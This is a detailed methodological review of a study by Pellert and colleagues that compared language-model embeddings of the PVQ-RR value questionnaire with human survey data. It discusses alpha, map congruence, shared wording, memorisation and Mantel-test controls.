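The five factors from the untreated similarities matched the human ones well for openness (a congruence of 0.92) and less well for conscientiousness (0.84) and neuroticism (0.80). Extraversion (0.64) and agreeableness (0.52) largely blended together. One factor consisted of ten reverse-keyed items from four traits, including "I don't talk a lot" and "I am not interested in abstract ideas". These items mainly have their negative phrasing in common.

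It is uncertain how far these findings apply to values, because the test used one English questionnaire and, for the embeddings, one family of models. It also compared single items, while Pellert and colleagues first average three items per value dimension. The PVQ-RR has no reverse-keyed items, which were the hardest part of the test. Even if SQuID mainly separates items by topic, it can still recover the value circle, provided that the goals people find hard to combine are also the ones they describe most differently.

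## How closely do the embeddings match human survey answers?

Pellert and colleagues compared the embeddings, after SQuID's subtraction, with people's answers. They checked whether the three items of each value dimension belong together, whether the same value dimensions go together or conflict, and whether the two value maps look alike. With their best model, Linq-Embed-Mistral, the items of a value dimension belong together about as clearly as they do in people's answers. The embedding similarities between value dimensions account for 55% of the variance in the human correlations. The model's map resembles the human one, but less closely than the maps of nearly all the national samples do. The other four models produced poorer maps.

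### Do the three items of a value belong together?

If three items describe the same value, people should answer them in similar ways. Psychologists usually check this with Cronbach's alpha, which compares the variances of the single items with the variance of their sum:

α = k/(k − 1) × (1 − Σσᵢ² / σ²ₜ)

Here k is the number of items, σᵢ² is the variance of item i across respondents, and σ²ₜ is the variance of the respondents' totals. Suppose four people rate three items:

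| Person | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 2 | 10 |
| C | 4 | 6 | 4 | 14 |
| D | 6 | 4 | 6 | 16 |
| Variance | 2 | 2 | 2 | 10 |

The three item variances add up to 6, so alpha is 1.5 × (1 − 6/10) = 0.6. If the answers to the three items were unrelated, the totals would also have a variance of 6, and alpha would be 0. If each person gave all three items the same rating, the totals would have a variance of 18, and alpha would be 1.

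When the three items have equal variances, alpha equals 3r/(1 + 2r), where r is their average correlation. An alpha of 0.70 corresponds to an average correlation of 0.44, and an alpha of 0.92 corresponds to 0.79.

Pellert and colleagues applied the same formula to the item vectors, with the vectors' coordinates in place of survey respondents. The human figures are averages over the 49 groups that Schwartz and Cieciuch studied.

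| Value dimension | Linq-Embed-Mistral | People | Other four models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-direction–thought | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.36 to 0.68 |
| Self-direction–action | 0.82 | 0.66 | 0.55 to 0.79 |
| Stimulation | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.65 to 0.73 |
| Hedonism | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.62 to 0.69 |
| Achievement | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.37 to 0.61 |
| Power–dominance | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.58 to 0.74 |
| Power–resources | 0.87 | 0.76 | 0.74 to 0.88 |
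| Face | 0.53 | 0.68 | 0.18 to 0.51 |
| Security–personal | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.49 to 0.62 |
| Security–societal | 0.91 | 0.77 | 0.58 to 0.81 |
| Tradition | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.70 to 0.82 |
| Conformity–rules | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.74 to 0.79 |
| Conformity–interpersonal | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.68 to 0.80 |
| Humility | 0.46 | 0.47 | −0.05 to 0.34 |
| Universalism–nature | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.66 to 0.86 |
| Universalism–concern | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.49 to 0.63 |
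| Universalism–tolerance | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.63 to 0.73 |
| Benevolence–caring | 0.89 | 0.74 | 0.72 to 0.77 |
| Benevolence–dependability | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.52 to 0.76 |
| Average | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.57 to 0.67 |

Linq-Embed-Mistral has a higher alpha than the human survey answers for 15 of the 19 value dimensions. Its alphas also tend to be high where the human alphas are, with a correlation of about 0.81, or 0.70 without humility, which has the lowest alpha in both. *An Empirical Comparison of Human Value Models* (Hanel, Litzellachner and Maio, 2018) also found the lowest alpha for humility in other human data, with alphas for the same questionnaire ranging from 0.59 for humility to 0.87 for universalism–nature. Linq-Embed-Mistral's lowest and highest alphas are for the same two values.

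The clearest exception is face, where all five models fall well below people. Perhaps people who care about a good public image usually also care about avoiding humiliation, even though the sentences describing the two have less in common.

Pellert and colleagues tested what alpha would be for meaningless vectors by replacing each item's embedding with 4,096 random numbers. The average alpha over 10,000 repetitions was −0.05. A slightly negative value is expected because subtracting the average of 57 unrelated vectors leaves an average similarity of −1/56, which corresponds to an alpha of about −0.06. The subtraction therefore does not explain the high alphas of the real embeddings. This check is useful because rules of thumb from survey research can fail on embeddings. When Yanitski and Westbury fitted a factor model to their personality items, a common measure indicated a good fit, but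 it also did so for every set of random embeddings.

### What alpha means without respondents

In a survey, alpha estimates reliability. People misread items, answer carelessly or are swayed by their mood, and these errors make a person's three ratings differ. A high alpha suggests that most of the differences between people's scores would reappear with three other items of the same kind.

An embedding contains no such errors, since the model gives an item the same vector each time. The coordinates of a vector average close to zero, so its variance is proportional to its squared length. For three item vectors d₁, d₂ and d₃, alpha is therefore approximately

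α = 3/2 × (1 − (|d₁|² + |d₂|² + |d₃|²) / |d₁ + d₂ + d₃|²)

The sum of the three vectors is longer the more closely they point in the same direction, so for embeddings, alpha measures how close together the model places three sentences. Linq-Embed-Mistral's higher average alpha (0.77 against 0.70) does not mean it measures values more reliably than a survey does.

Near-paraphrases raise alpha without improving the measurement. If three items have pairwise similarities of 0.3, alpha is 0.56. Rewording one item as a near-copy of another, with a similarity of 0.9, raises alpha to 0.75, although the questionnaire now covers less. This also happens in surveys, because people tend to give the same answer to two versions of one statement. The effect should be especially strong in an embedding model, which is trained to place paraphrases together. Power–resources, for example, has one item about being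 wealthy and another about having the power that money can bring. Schwartz and Cieciuch noted that these two are closer in meaning to each other than to the third item, which is about owning things that show one's wealth. Linq-Embed-Mistral's alpha for this value is 0.87, compared with 0.76 in people.

Another difference is that the human alphas come from raw ratings and the embedding alphas from centred vectors. Centring the human ratings would probably lower their alphas. Alpha would be nearly useless for raw embeddings. In Yanitski and Westbury's data, personality items for different traits had an average raw similarity of 0.57, so three items about unrelated traits would reach an alpha of about 0.80.

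Alpha shows that the model groups the items much as the questionnaire does. It does not measure which values conflict, so it cannot show whether the embeddings reproduce the value circle.

### Do the same values go together?

Pellert and colleagues compared the 171 correlations between value dimensions from the embeddings with the corresponding 171 from people's centred ratings, and found a correlation of 0.74 between the two sets.

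Squaring 0.74 gives 0.55, so a straight line through the 171 points accounts for 55% of the variance in the human correlations. Using the embeddings to guess how strongly two values correlate in people, instead of always guessing the average of all pairs, would make the typical error about a third smaller, since √(1 − 0.55) is 0.67. This is a substantial improvement for a method that uses no survey answers, but many individual guesses would still be far off.

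A correlation measures how similar two patterns are, regardless of scale. It could still be 1 if every opposition in the embeddings were twice as strong as in people. The correlation of 0.74 therefore does not mean that the embeddings predict the size of each human correlation.

Other researchers have found similar agreement with other questionnaires. Yanitski and Westbury cite a 2025 study by Feraco and Toffalini, who compared embeddings of items about character strengths with the answers of 31,697 people and found a correlation of 0.67. That study compared single items, and agreement should be easier to reach when three items are averaged for each value.

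Pellert and colleagues give an interval of 0.66 to 0.80 for their correlation, which matches what one gets by treating the 171 pairs of values as independent. The pairs are not independent, because each value appears in 18 of them. If the model misplaces stimulation, for example, all 18 of its correlations may be wrong together. Yanitski and Westbury avoided this problem by resampling whole items, which made their interval more than twice as wide as it would have been if they had treated the pairs as independent. Pellert and colleagues' interval is probably too narrow.

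### The remaining 45%

Pellert and colleagues suggest three reasons why the embeddings leave 45% of the variance unexplained. Ratings and embeddings may capture different things, people's answers contain noise, and the text used to train the model may be biased. They leave separating these reasons to future research, but the human data can already be used to narrow them down somewhat.

Sampling error explains almost none of it, because with over 50,000 respondents the standard error of a pooled correlation is only about 0.006.

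*COMPASS 2.0* (Lin, 2026) shows how much more sampling noise matters in small samples. Lin studied clinical interviews with 275 people who had also filled out questionnaires on depression and post-traumatic stress. The correlations between symptoms in one sample of 189 people agreed with those in another sample of 86 at only 0.56. Lin also split each sample randomly in half and compared the halves, which gave reliabilities of 0.68 and 0.46. Two tables of correlations can be expected to agree at most at about the square root of the product of their reliabilities, here √(0.68 × 0.46) = 0.56, so the two samples agreed as well as their size allowed. The human table for the values has a reliability close to 1 because its sample is far larger, and the embeddings have no sampling noise, so the ceiling for their agreement is also close to 1, well above the 0.74 that Pellert and colleagues found.

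Adding respondents does not remove errors in individual answers. These errors pull correlations towards zero, especially for values with a low alpha. In the standard formula, the observed correlation is the true one multiplied by the square root of the product of the two alphas. This factor is √(0.47 × 0.65) = 0.55 for humility and self-direction–thought, and √(0.80 × 0.83) = 0.81 for tradition and universalism–nature. A true correlation of −0.30 would appear as −0.17 for the first pair and −0.24 for the second. This uneven shrinking could explain some of the mismatch. However, item-specific wording also weakens the similarities between averaged embeddings, especially for values with a low alpha, such as humility. The two tables therefore share part of the distortion, which limits how much of the 45% it can explain.

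Some of the mismatch may come from the choice of human data. Pellert and colleagues embedded the English questionnaire but compared the results with an average over 49 groups and 32 language versions. The embeddings might match English-speaking respondents better than they match this average. Pellert and colleagues propose comparing models with individual countries, which would test this.

A straight line may also be the wrong way to summarize the relationship. In Yanitski and Westbury's personality data, where opposed items were about as similar as unrelated ones, a line accounted for 21% of the variance in the text similarities and a curve for 40%. If the value dimensions show a similar curve, part of the 45% reflects the shape of the relationship. Fitting a curve to the 171 pairs would show whether they do.

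Any mismatch that remains after these corrections would be a real difference between how people describe goals and how they combine them. Yanitski and Westbury cite an example from psychiatry. In a 2026 study of 145 psychiatric symptoms by Kojima and colleagues, insomnia and physical complaints formed one group in people's answers but not in the embeddings. The two may occur together for bodily reasons, even if people don't describe them in similar words. For values, nobody has yet measured how much of the 45% comes from such differences.

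### Comparing the maps

Pellert and colleagues used ordinal MDS to draw a map of the values from each table of correlations. The orientation of these maps is arbitrary, so the team aligned the two maps with Procrustes rotation. This method shifts, turns and mirrors one map until its points lie as close as possible to the corresponding points on the other, without changing how the values are arranged relative to one another.

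They then computed a congruence coefficient for each axis, which is the cosine similarity between the values' positions on the two maps. Suppose four values have the horizontal positions 2, 1, −1 and −2 on the human map. If the two values on the right swap places on the embedding map, and so do the two on the left, the positions become 1, 2, −2 and −1. The coefficient is then 8/10, or 0.8. So a coefficient of this size is possible even when the values are in a visibly different order on the two maps.

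For Linq-Embed-Mistral, the coefficients were 0.88 and 0.82. Their average, 0.85, is what one would get if all 19 values were evenly spaced on a perfect circle and the embeddings shifted each by 32 degrees, half of them clockwise and half anticlockwise. Neighbouring values on such a circle are 19 degrees apart, so each value would be a little less than two places from where it belongs. The actual shifts around the circle are probably smaller, since values on the two maps can also differ in their distance from the centre.

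Pellert and colleagues call the similarity "fair", citing a convention that uses the term for coefficients from 0.85 to 0.94, but the coefficient of 0.82 is below that range. The convention is approximate. Yanitski and Westbury explain that it is based on experienced researchers' judgements of how similar pairs of factors looked, and that these judgements varied widely. *From Affect to Values* (2025), which derives value scores from people's writing, applies the same limits to value maps. Schwartz and Cieciuch required more than 0.90 for a match and counted anything below 0.85 as a clear mismatch. By their standard, the embedding map is a clear mismatch on one axis and falls between a mismatch and a match on the other.

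The resemblance is not due to chance. Rotating and mirroring two random arrangements of 19 points to fit each other gives coefficients that average a little under 0.3, and Pellert and colleagues' own test with random vectors found p < 0.001. But a match can be better than chance without being close. *A Modified Tucker's Congruence Coefficient for Factor Matching* warns that significance tests are of limited use here, since coefficients below 0.80 are often significant even when the factors are known to differ.

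The embedding map places the three universalism values close together and roughly opposite the two power values. It also places the self-direction values far from the conformity values. Both oppositions are central to Schwartz's theory. Pellert and colleagues found that the embedding and survey maps overlap most closely for the security values, conformity–interpersonal and power–resources.

Stimulation is one of the values whose position differs, as it is closer to hedonism in the embeddings than on the human map. The two are neighbours in Schwartz's theory, and an exciting life and a pleasurable one are easy to describe in similar words. Human samples can show larger deviations than this. In *Values and Behavior Among Minorities in Southwest China*, only 12 of the 19 values fitted the theoretical order. Hedonism and stimulation traded places, and the two benevolence values traded places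 with universalism and security values.

Some of the disagreement may also come from flattening 171 correlations onto a plane. A map's Stress measures how much this distorts them. *From Affect to Values* treats a normalised Stress of 0.05 as good and 0.20 as poor. Pellert and colleagues give no Stress value for their maps, so it is hard to tell how much of the disagreement comes from flattening. As a check, they replaced MDS with principal component analysis, another way of reducing data to two dimensions. The values formed similar clusters, but the circle was less clear.

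### What "on par with human data" can mean

The title of Pellert and colleagues' paper describes the embeddings as recovering value dimensions "on par with human data". This is numerically correct for internal consistency, since the embeddings' average alpha is slightly higher than that of people. But alpha estimates measurement error in people's survey answers, while in embeddings it measures how similar the sentences are.

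The correlations and the map use human data as the standard, so the embeddings cannot do better than those data. We can still check whether they match the standard as well as a new group of people would. Schwartz and Cieciuch compared each group's own map with the pooled one, which gives the figures needed for this check.

| Map compared with the pooled human map | First axis | Second axis | Average |
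|---|---|---|---|
| A single human group, on average | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Linq-Embed-Mistral | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.85 |

All 49 groups matched the pooled map better than the embeddings did on the first axis, and at least 46 did on the second. On the evenly spaced circle described above, the average human group is off by about one place and the embeddings by nearly two.

This comparison slightly favours the human groups, because each contributed one forty-ninth of the pooled map. Pellert and colleagues also redrew the pooled map, so their axes may not line up exactly with Schwartz and Cieciuch's. Neither effect seems large enough to close the gap. On the map, the best embeddings only come close to the least typical national samples, so "on par" is too strong. Coming that close is still remarkable for a method that used only 57 sentences.

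Agreement on structure also leaves out information about particular people, which every survey provides. In a study of clinical interviews, Lin used language models to score what participants said against each questionnaire item, then compared the structure of these scores with the structure of participants' own answers. When Lin randomly paired each person's speech with someone else's questionnaire, the agreement stayed the same, because a table of correlations does not depend on how people are matched across the two sources. Checking whether the scores describe the right person requires a separate test. In one such test, depression scores from speech correlated at 0.54 with participants' own depression scores.

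The embeddings of the PVQ-RR involve no participants, so they can't measure anyone's value priorities. They could, however, help a researcher predict which items will group together in a new questionnaire.

### Results across models

How closely the embeddings match survey answers depends heavily on the model. Of the five models Pellert and colleagues tested, only Linq-Embed-Mistral came near the conventional cutoff of 0.85 on both axes.

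| Model | Size (adjustable numbers) | Average alpha | First axis | Second axis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linq-Embed-Mistral | 7.1 billion | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| Gemini | Not disclosed | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| KaLM | 494 million | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| jina-embeddings-v3 | 572 million | 0.67 | 0.37 | 0.78 |
| mpnet-personality | 109 million | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.26 |

A model can have a high alpha and still produce a poor map. Gemini has a lower average alpha than KaLM and jina-embeddings-v3, but its map is closer to the human one. The jina model groups the items of each value fairly well, but it largely misses one of the two main contrasts between values while reproducing the other.

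The map from mpnet-personality matches the human map least well. Its two coefficients average 0.40, which is not far above the level of random arrangements. Its second axis resembles the first human axis (0.29) slightly more than the second (0.26). This model is the smallest, which may be part of the reason. Its specialised training on psychological questionnaires may be another, because it ignored the sign of correlations and so would draw opposing values together.

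Pellert and colleagues chose Linq-Embed-Mistral because it was the best open model at judging sentence similarity on the public Massive Text Embedding Benchmark. Gemini was the best closed model on the benchmark as a whole. These two models also produced the best value maps, and Pellert and colleagues expect future models with higher benchmark scores to do even better. That is plausible, but the comparison covers only five models, which also differ in size and training data.

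No one seems to have published a test of newer models on the PVQ-RR or an independent replication of the original result. The closest test is Yanitski and Westbury's, which applied SQuID to personality items with the newer Qwen3-Embedding-8B. Their correlation of 0.49 is not comparable with the 0.74 for values because they used single items, many of them reverse-keyed. A direct replication would take little work, since Pellert and colleagues have published their code, the human correlations are in Schwartz and Cieciuch's supplement, and a new model would only have to embed the same 57 items.

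## Could shared wording, memorisation or analysis choices produce the match?

The correlation of 0.74 between the embeddings and people's answers is almost certainly not due to chance, but it could have simpler causes than a value structure in language. Items may resemble each other because they repeat the same words, or because the questionnaire was in the models' training data. Pellert and colleagues may also have made analysis choices that favoured a close match. Shared words probably explain part of the match, though they cannot easily produce the opposition between values on opposite sides of the circle. Memorisation is harder to judge because nobody has tested it directly for embeddings of the PVQ-RR.

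### Shared words within a value

Questionnaires describe each goal several times, often in similar words. All three PVQ-RR items for universalism–nature mention nature or the natural environment, and Linq-Embed-Mistral's alpha for this value is 0.92. The three hedonism items, which are about having a good time, enjoying life's pleasures and having fun, have no noun in common. Their alpha is lower, at 0.72, but about the same as in people. Repeated words may therefore bring items closer together, but they may not be necessary for it.

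Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, measured this closeness in the PVQ-40, an older questionnaire with 40 items for the ten original values. They used a small general-purpose embedding model and did not subtract an average. The average cosine similarity was 0.56 between items for the same value and 0.43 between items for different values, a gap of 0.13. Across two value questionnaires and two personality questionnaires, the gap ranged from 0.07 to 0.15.

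The gap varied widely between values. Pairs of stimulation items and pairs of hedonism items both had an average similarity of 0.72. Tradition, at 0.44, was barely above the average for items of different values, and security, at 0.43, was slightly below it. Security in this older questionnaire covers both personal safety and the stability of society, so its items have less in common. Four other embedding models gave smaller gaps for the PVQ-40, from 0.03 to 0.12, though some models produce a narrower range of similarities overall.

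A gap of this kind could come from meaning as well as repeated words, since three descriptions of one goal should be close in meaning even if they share no words. Song and colleagues therefore rewrote all 40 items to make the value less obvious. The power item about wanting to be rich became one about a bank balance that keeps growing. A conformity item about following rules became one about someone waiting at a red light at an empty intersection at 3 a.m. After the rewriting, the share of items closest to the definition of their own value fell from 77.5% to 42.5%, compared with about 10% by chance. The embedding model relied heavily on obvious wording, but it still placed many items correctly without it.

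In a second comparison, Song and colleagues used texts that do not state their goal. These were answers to everyday questions and personal dilemmas, which 681 people had rated for similarity to their own thinking. An answer was linked to a value if people who hold that value tend to identify with the answer. Answers linked to the same value were no closer to each other in the embeddings than answers linked to different values (a gap of −0.001). Embeddings can therefore group texts that describe a goal, as every PVQ-RR item does, but fail to group texts that are connected to a value only through people's reactions.

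### Shared words around the circle

Closeness between the embeddings of items that measure the same value raises alpha but cannot produce the circle of values. Shared words could therefore affect the circle only if they also connect items from different values.

Some of them surely do. Eight of the 171 pairs carry the name of the same original value, such as power–dominance and power–resources, or any two of the three universalism values. Suppose the embeddings contained only one piece of information, namely that these eight pairs are more similar than the rest. Their correlation with the human table would then be

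r = d × √(p(1 − p)), where p = 8/171

Here d is the difference between the average human correlation of the eight pairs and that of the other 163, measured in standard deviations across all 171 pairs. The square root is 0.21, so a difference of two standard deviations would give an r of 0.42, or 18% of the variance. An r of 0.74 would require a difference of 3.5 standard deviations, which is implausibly large. The eight pairs could therefore account for much of the match, but hardly all of it. Recomputing the correlation without them would show how much they contribute.

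The oppositions are harder to explain by shared words. Two values may have no distinctive words in common whether they are a quarter of the way around the circle from each other or on opposite sides. A count of shared words would then treat the two cases alike, while the human correlations keep falling with distance. Broader similarities of topic could still produce this pattern. For example, some items are about the person's own success and others are about society. But Schwartz's theory also distinguishes goals that concern oneself from goals that concern others, so this kind of topic is difficult to separate from the value.

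A word-overlap baseline would largely show whether shared wording produces the match. It would give each item a vector with an entry for every word in the questionnaire, weight rare words more heavily so that "important" counts for little, and then follow the same steps as for the embeddings. If its correlation with the human table came close to 0.74, the language model would be adding little. If it were far lower, repeated words could not be the main explanation. Pellert and colleagues report no such baseline.

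It is hard to predict whether a text-based method will match survey data. Yanitski and Westbury describe a 2014 study by Arnulf and colleagues that used latent semantic analysis, an older technique that represents words by the texts they occur in. The technique predicted almost nothing about people's answers to a five-factor personality questionnaire. Modern sentence embeddings have since recovered structure in questionnaires of this type, so they must capture something that the older technique missed.

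### Memorisation

Pellert and colleagues acknowledge that the PVQ-RR is openly available online and that the models may have memorised its items and the underlying theory. They do not consider this crucial, because they told the models nothing about the aim of reconstructing value configurations. They add that Linq-Embed-Mistral is only moderate in size and does well on a wide range of benchmark tasks, which suggests general ability.

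Whether a model can detect the study's aim matters more for a chat model, which could identify the text as a questionnaire and adjust its answers. If an embedding model's training data included papers that list the items for each value together, training could have moved those items' vectors closer together regardless of the study's aim. Linq-Embed-Mistral also received the PVQ-RR's own instructions with the items, which made its input more like the published questionnaire. Running the model again without the instructions would show whether they affect the result.

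Han, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, tested 21 chat models on four questionnaires, including the PVQ-40. Smaller models generally showed weaker signs of memorisation than larger ones from the same family, but Qwen provided an exception. When the researchers removed the most informative word from each item, a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters supplied it 29% of the time, while one with 235 billion did so 18% of the time. Linq-Embed-Mistral has 7.1 billion parameters, fewer than any of the tested models whose size is public, which makes memorisation less likely but does not rule it out.

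Han and colleagues conclude that the PVQ-40 shows strong contamination. Their results support familiarity with its content more than recall of its exact text:

| Task on the PVQ-40 | Average of 21 models | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Supplying the missing key word | 57% correct | 41% for a model near the bottom of the group |
| Writing out an item from its number | Similarity of 0.37 to the real item | 0.41 for a general definition of the value |
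| Naming the value an item measures | 0.91 (1 = perfect) | About 0.10 for guessing |

Han and colleagues tested 21 models for memorisation of the PVQ-40, but a model can often guess a missing word from the rest of the sentence, and they note that they have no score for a model that has certainly never seen the questionnaire. When the models wrote out items, their attempts were on average no closer to the originals than a definition of the value would have been. A model can also name the value an item measures without having memorised the item, because the wording often makes it clear. None of the models was an embedding model, and Pellert and colleagues used a different questionnaire.

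Rewording the items would test whether a model has memorised their text, but not whether it has learned the theory. Descriptions of Schwartz's circle put achievement next to power, which could affect the vectors of any sentence about either value. One way to detect this is to check whether the embeddings match the theory or the survey data where the two differ. On the human map, for example, the values are unevenly spaced, and societal security is closer to universalism than Schwartz and Cieciuch expected.

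A researcher could place the 19 values evenly around a circle, use the distances between them to predict the human and the embedding correlations, and compare the two sets of prediction errors. If the errors also agreed, memorised theory would be a poor explanation, because the textbook circle does not contain the patterns in them. Shared wording could still make the errors agree, so this test would need to include the word-overlap baseline.

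### 171 pairs from only 19 value dimensions

The interval of 0.66 to 0.80 around the correlation of 0.74 is probably too narrow, because it treats the 171 pairs as independent. Yanitski and Westbury's results suggest how much wider it should be. Resampling their 50 personality items gave an interval of 0.34 to 0.58, whereas the formula for independent pairs would have given about 0.41 to 0.50. Uncertainty usually shrinks with the square root of the number of things resampled, so 19 value dimensions should give about 1.6 times as much uncertainty as 50 items. Applying this to the correlation of 0.74 gives an interval of roughly 0.60 to 0.83. This is only a rough guide, because the two data sets differ in other ways, but even a correlation of 0.60 would be a substantial match.

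A Mantel test checks whether the human and embedding tables match without treating the pairs as independent. It keeps the human table fixed and shuffles the names of the value dimensions in the embedding table, so that, for example, all of stimulation's similarities are assigned to tradition. It then recomputes the correlation between the tables and repeats the process thousands of times. The p-value is the share of arrangements, including the original, that match the human table at least as well as the original does.

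An invented example with four values shows why this matters:

| Pair | Embeddings | People |
|---|---|---|
| Achievement and power | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Benevolence and universalism | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Achievement and benevolence | −0.6 | −0.5 |
| Power and universalism | −0.6 | −0.5 |
| Achievement and universalism | −1 | −0.5 |
| Power and benevolence | −1 | −0.5 |

The two columns correlate at 0.97, but the Mantel test's p-value is 8/24, or one in three. There are only 24 ways to assign the four names, and the eight that keep achievement with power and benevolence with universalism all give a correlation of 0.97. Treating the six pairs as independent gives a misleadingly low p-value of about 0.001.

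A correlation of 0.74 would almost certainly pass a test that shuffles the 19 value labels, which can be arranged in about 10¹⁷ ways. If the pairs of values were independent, chance correlations would have a standard deviation of about 0.08. Even if shuffling made them vary three times as much, 0.74 would be more than three standard deviations from zero. The test also allows for the effects of SQuID's subtraction, because every shuffled table contains the same negative similarities as the original.

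Passing would still not rule out shared words as the explanation, since the eight pairs with a common name could be enough to produce a significant result. A stricter version would keep these pairs together by exchanging the five two-part values (self-direction, power, security, conformity and benevolence) only with one another and the six undivided values only with one another, leaving universalism in place. If the true arrangement still stood out among the 86,400 this allows, the embeddings would have to contain information about the wider order of the circle.

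Pellert and colleagues compared their results with random vectors. These are a weak baseline because they have no structure, so embeddings of almost any real text would differ from them. Yanitski and Westbury make this point about their own comparison with random embeddings, and they also shuffled the trait labels of their items 1,000 times. On a scale where 1 means identical groupings, their factors scored 0.53 for agreement with the Big Five, and no shuffled version scored above 0.29.

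Other studies have used shuffling as a control with Schwartz's values. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025) compares directions inside language models with the circle of ten values and finds a better fit than with shuffled value labels. *Beyond Independent Labels* (2026), on detecting values in texts, arranges the 19 values around a circle in random order to check whether the true order helps. These studies show that the control is practical, but neither applies it to embeddings of the PVQ-RR.

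### The best of five models

The correlation of 0.74 comes from Linq-Embed-Mistral, the best of the five models. Pellert and colleagues do not report this correlation for the other four, but they do report how closely each model's map matches the human one. Averaged over both axes, the coefficient for that match is 0.85 for Linq-Embed-Mistral and 0.63 for all five models together.

Picking the best of several results tends to overstate how well that model performs. If all five models were equally good and their scores varied by chance with a standard deviation of 0.06, the best would be about 0.07 above the average. The actual differences between the maps are much larger, so luck is unlikely to explain Linq-Embed-Mistral's lead. The model also ranks high on a public benchmark, which is an independent reason to expect it to do well. The 0.74 is therefore better read as one strong model's result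 than as a typical result for embeddings.

Yanitski and Westbury compared three sizes of one model family. They used the largest for their main analysis because it was the only one in which two common methods both found the expected five factors. When they fixed the number of factors at five for every model, the middle-sized one matched the Big Five best (0.69, compared with 0.50 for the smallest and 0.53 for the largest). On a questionnaire about depression, anxiety and stress, agreement rose with model size, from 0.41 to 0.70 to 0.83. Researchers who choose a model after seeing such results can therefore reach quite different conclusions depending on which one they pick.

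### A stronger test

A better study would specify the model, prompt, analysis steps and measure of agreement in advance, then run the same analysis on the original items with and without SQuID's subtraction. For personality items, raw embeddings matched people's answers almost as well as embeddings with the subtraction applied (0.46 and 0.49). If raw embeddings also did almost as well for values, the subtraction could not explain the match.

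The next step would be to embed paraphrased items. Song and colleagues have published rewritten versions of all 40 PVQ-40 items, so a first test would take little work. However, they replaced general goals with specific behaviour, which changes more than the wording. A good match would be strong evidence against shared wording as the explanation, but a poor one could mean either that the original match depended on wording or that the new items no longer expressed the value clearly. Several milder paraphrases of each item would be easier to interpret, especially if people also rated them.

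To rule out memorisation of the items, researchers would need a questionnaire written after the model's release and kept offline until the analysis was finished, along with people's answers to it. With 1,000 respondents, the standard error of each correlation would be about 0.03, which is small enough for this purpose.

Two studies described by Yanitski and Westbury partly address memorisation. Hommel and Arslan tested their model's predictions on new items in a preregistered study, though they had trained that model on survey correlations. Garrido and colleagues (2025) used personality items written by GPT-4o, so the model could not have memorised them from a published questionnaire. A clustering method found the intended number of dimensions in 43% of 500 sets of items, and in nearly all of them after the researchers removed redundant and unstable items. The researchers checked these results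 against the intended number of dimensions, not against people's answers.

The existing translations of the PVQ-RR offer another test. Items that share a word in English may not share one in Korean or Finnish, so researchers could check whether the match is weaker in languages where the items overlap less. They would need a model that handles all the languages well, because poor handling of a language could also weaken the match. *Evaluating cross-encoders for semantic similarity assessment in psychological questionnaires* (2026) examines the related question of whether predictions are more accurate when the items are in the language the model was trained on.

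Kojima and colleagues' work on psychiatric symptoms in Japanese shows why such a study should look beyond overall agreement. One general factor was nearly identical in the embeddings and in people's answers, with a congruence of 0.97, but the narrower factors, which separate groups of symptoms, diverged. For values, SQuID subtracts the general component, and Schwartz's circle depends entirely on the finer differences.

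## Why would the wording of a question predict how people answer it?

People tend to answer questions with similar meanings in similar ways, so a method that measures meaning can predict some of the correlations between survey answers before anyone has taken the survey. In the most relevant human studies of values, people judged how similar values are in meaning, without rating their importance, and these judgements produced a map much like Schwartz's circle. Embeddings of value items therefore most plausibly capture people's shared concepts of values, and their motives only indirectly.

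### The semantic theory of survey response

Arnulf, Larsen and colleagues argue in *Predicting Survey Responses* (2014) that much of the structure in survey data comes from the meaning of the questions. They call this the semantic theory of survey response. In their example, a researcher may not know whether a respondent will agree with "Today is Monday", but anyone who does will almost certainly agree with "Tomorrow is Tuesday". "I like to work here" and "I do not want to quit this job" are linked in the same way, but more loosely.

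Psychologists want some of this overlap, since three items can only measure one value if they mean similar things. The overlap becomes a problem when it extends to items for different constructs. For example, if "good leadership" partly means motivating people, a correlation between good leadership and motivated staff would appear in any group that understood the questions.

To test the theory, Arnulf and colleagues compared the text similarity of survey items with the correlations between people's answers. They measured similarity with latent semantic analysis, trained on newspapers, business magazines and press releases, and with a second method that looks up words in a lexical database. They then used regression to measure how much of the variance in the correlations the similarities explained.

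| Questionnaire | Respondents | Explained by text similarity | After adding which scale each item belongs to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leadership | 1,649 people at a financial company | 79% | 86% |
| Leadership, motivation and work outcomes | 255 people at a research agency | 53% | 68% |
| Several leadership and motivation scales | 981 people in the armed forces | 47% | 87% |
| Five-factor personality questionnaire | 5,332 business students | 0.4% | – |

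The text-only figures are more informative. When Arnulf and colleagues added information about scales, their regression had a separate term for each pair of scales. Such a regression reproduces the observed average correlations between scales whatever the text similarities are, so the predicted averages were identical to the observed ones.

The 79% also depends on some human judgment. In the first survey, 264 of the 990 pairs of items correlated negatively, and the text methods could not identify these pairs because they rate sentences like "It is raining" and "It is not raining" as very similar. Arnulf and colleagues therefore used leadership theory to assign the negative signs, counting any similarity between two passive styles of leadership and everything else as negative. This gave the right sign for 255 of the 264 pairs. The passive styles correlated at −0.19 and −0.36 with good outcomes,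 while most of the other styles correlated at about 0.5. Knowing which styles were passive could therefore explain much of the variation without any measure of text similarity.

The respondents answered in Norwegian, but Arnulf and colleagues computed the similarities in English, so the match cannot depend entirely on quirks of phrasing in one language. They conclude that if a survey's structure follows from what the questions mean, finding the same structure in another country may show only that the translation was good. This complicates cross-cultural research, and *Culture Blind Leadership Research* (2020) takes the argument further.

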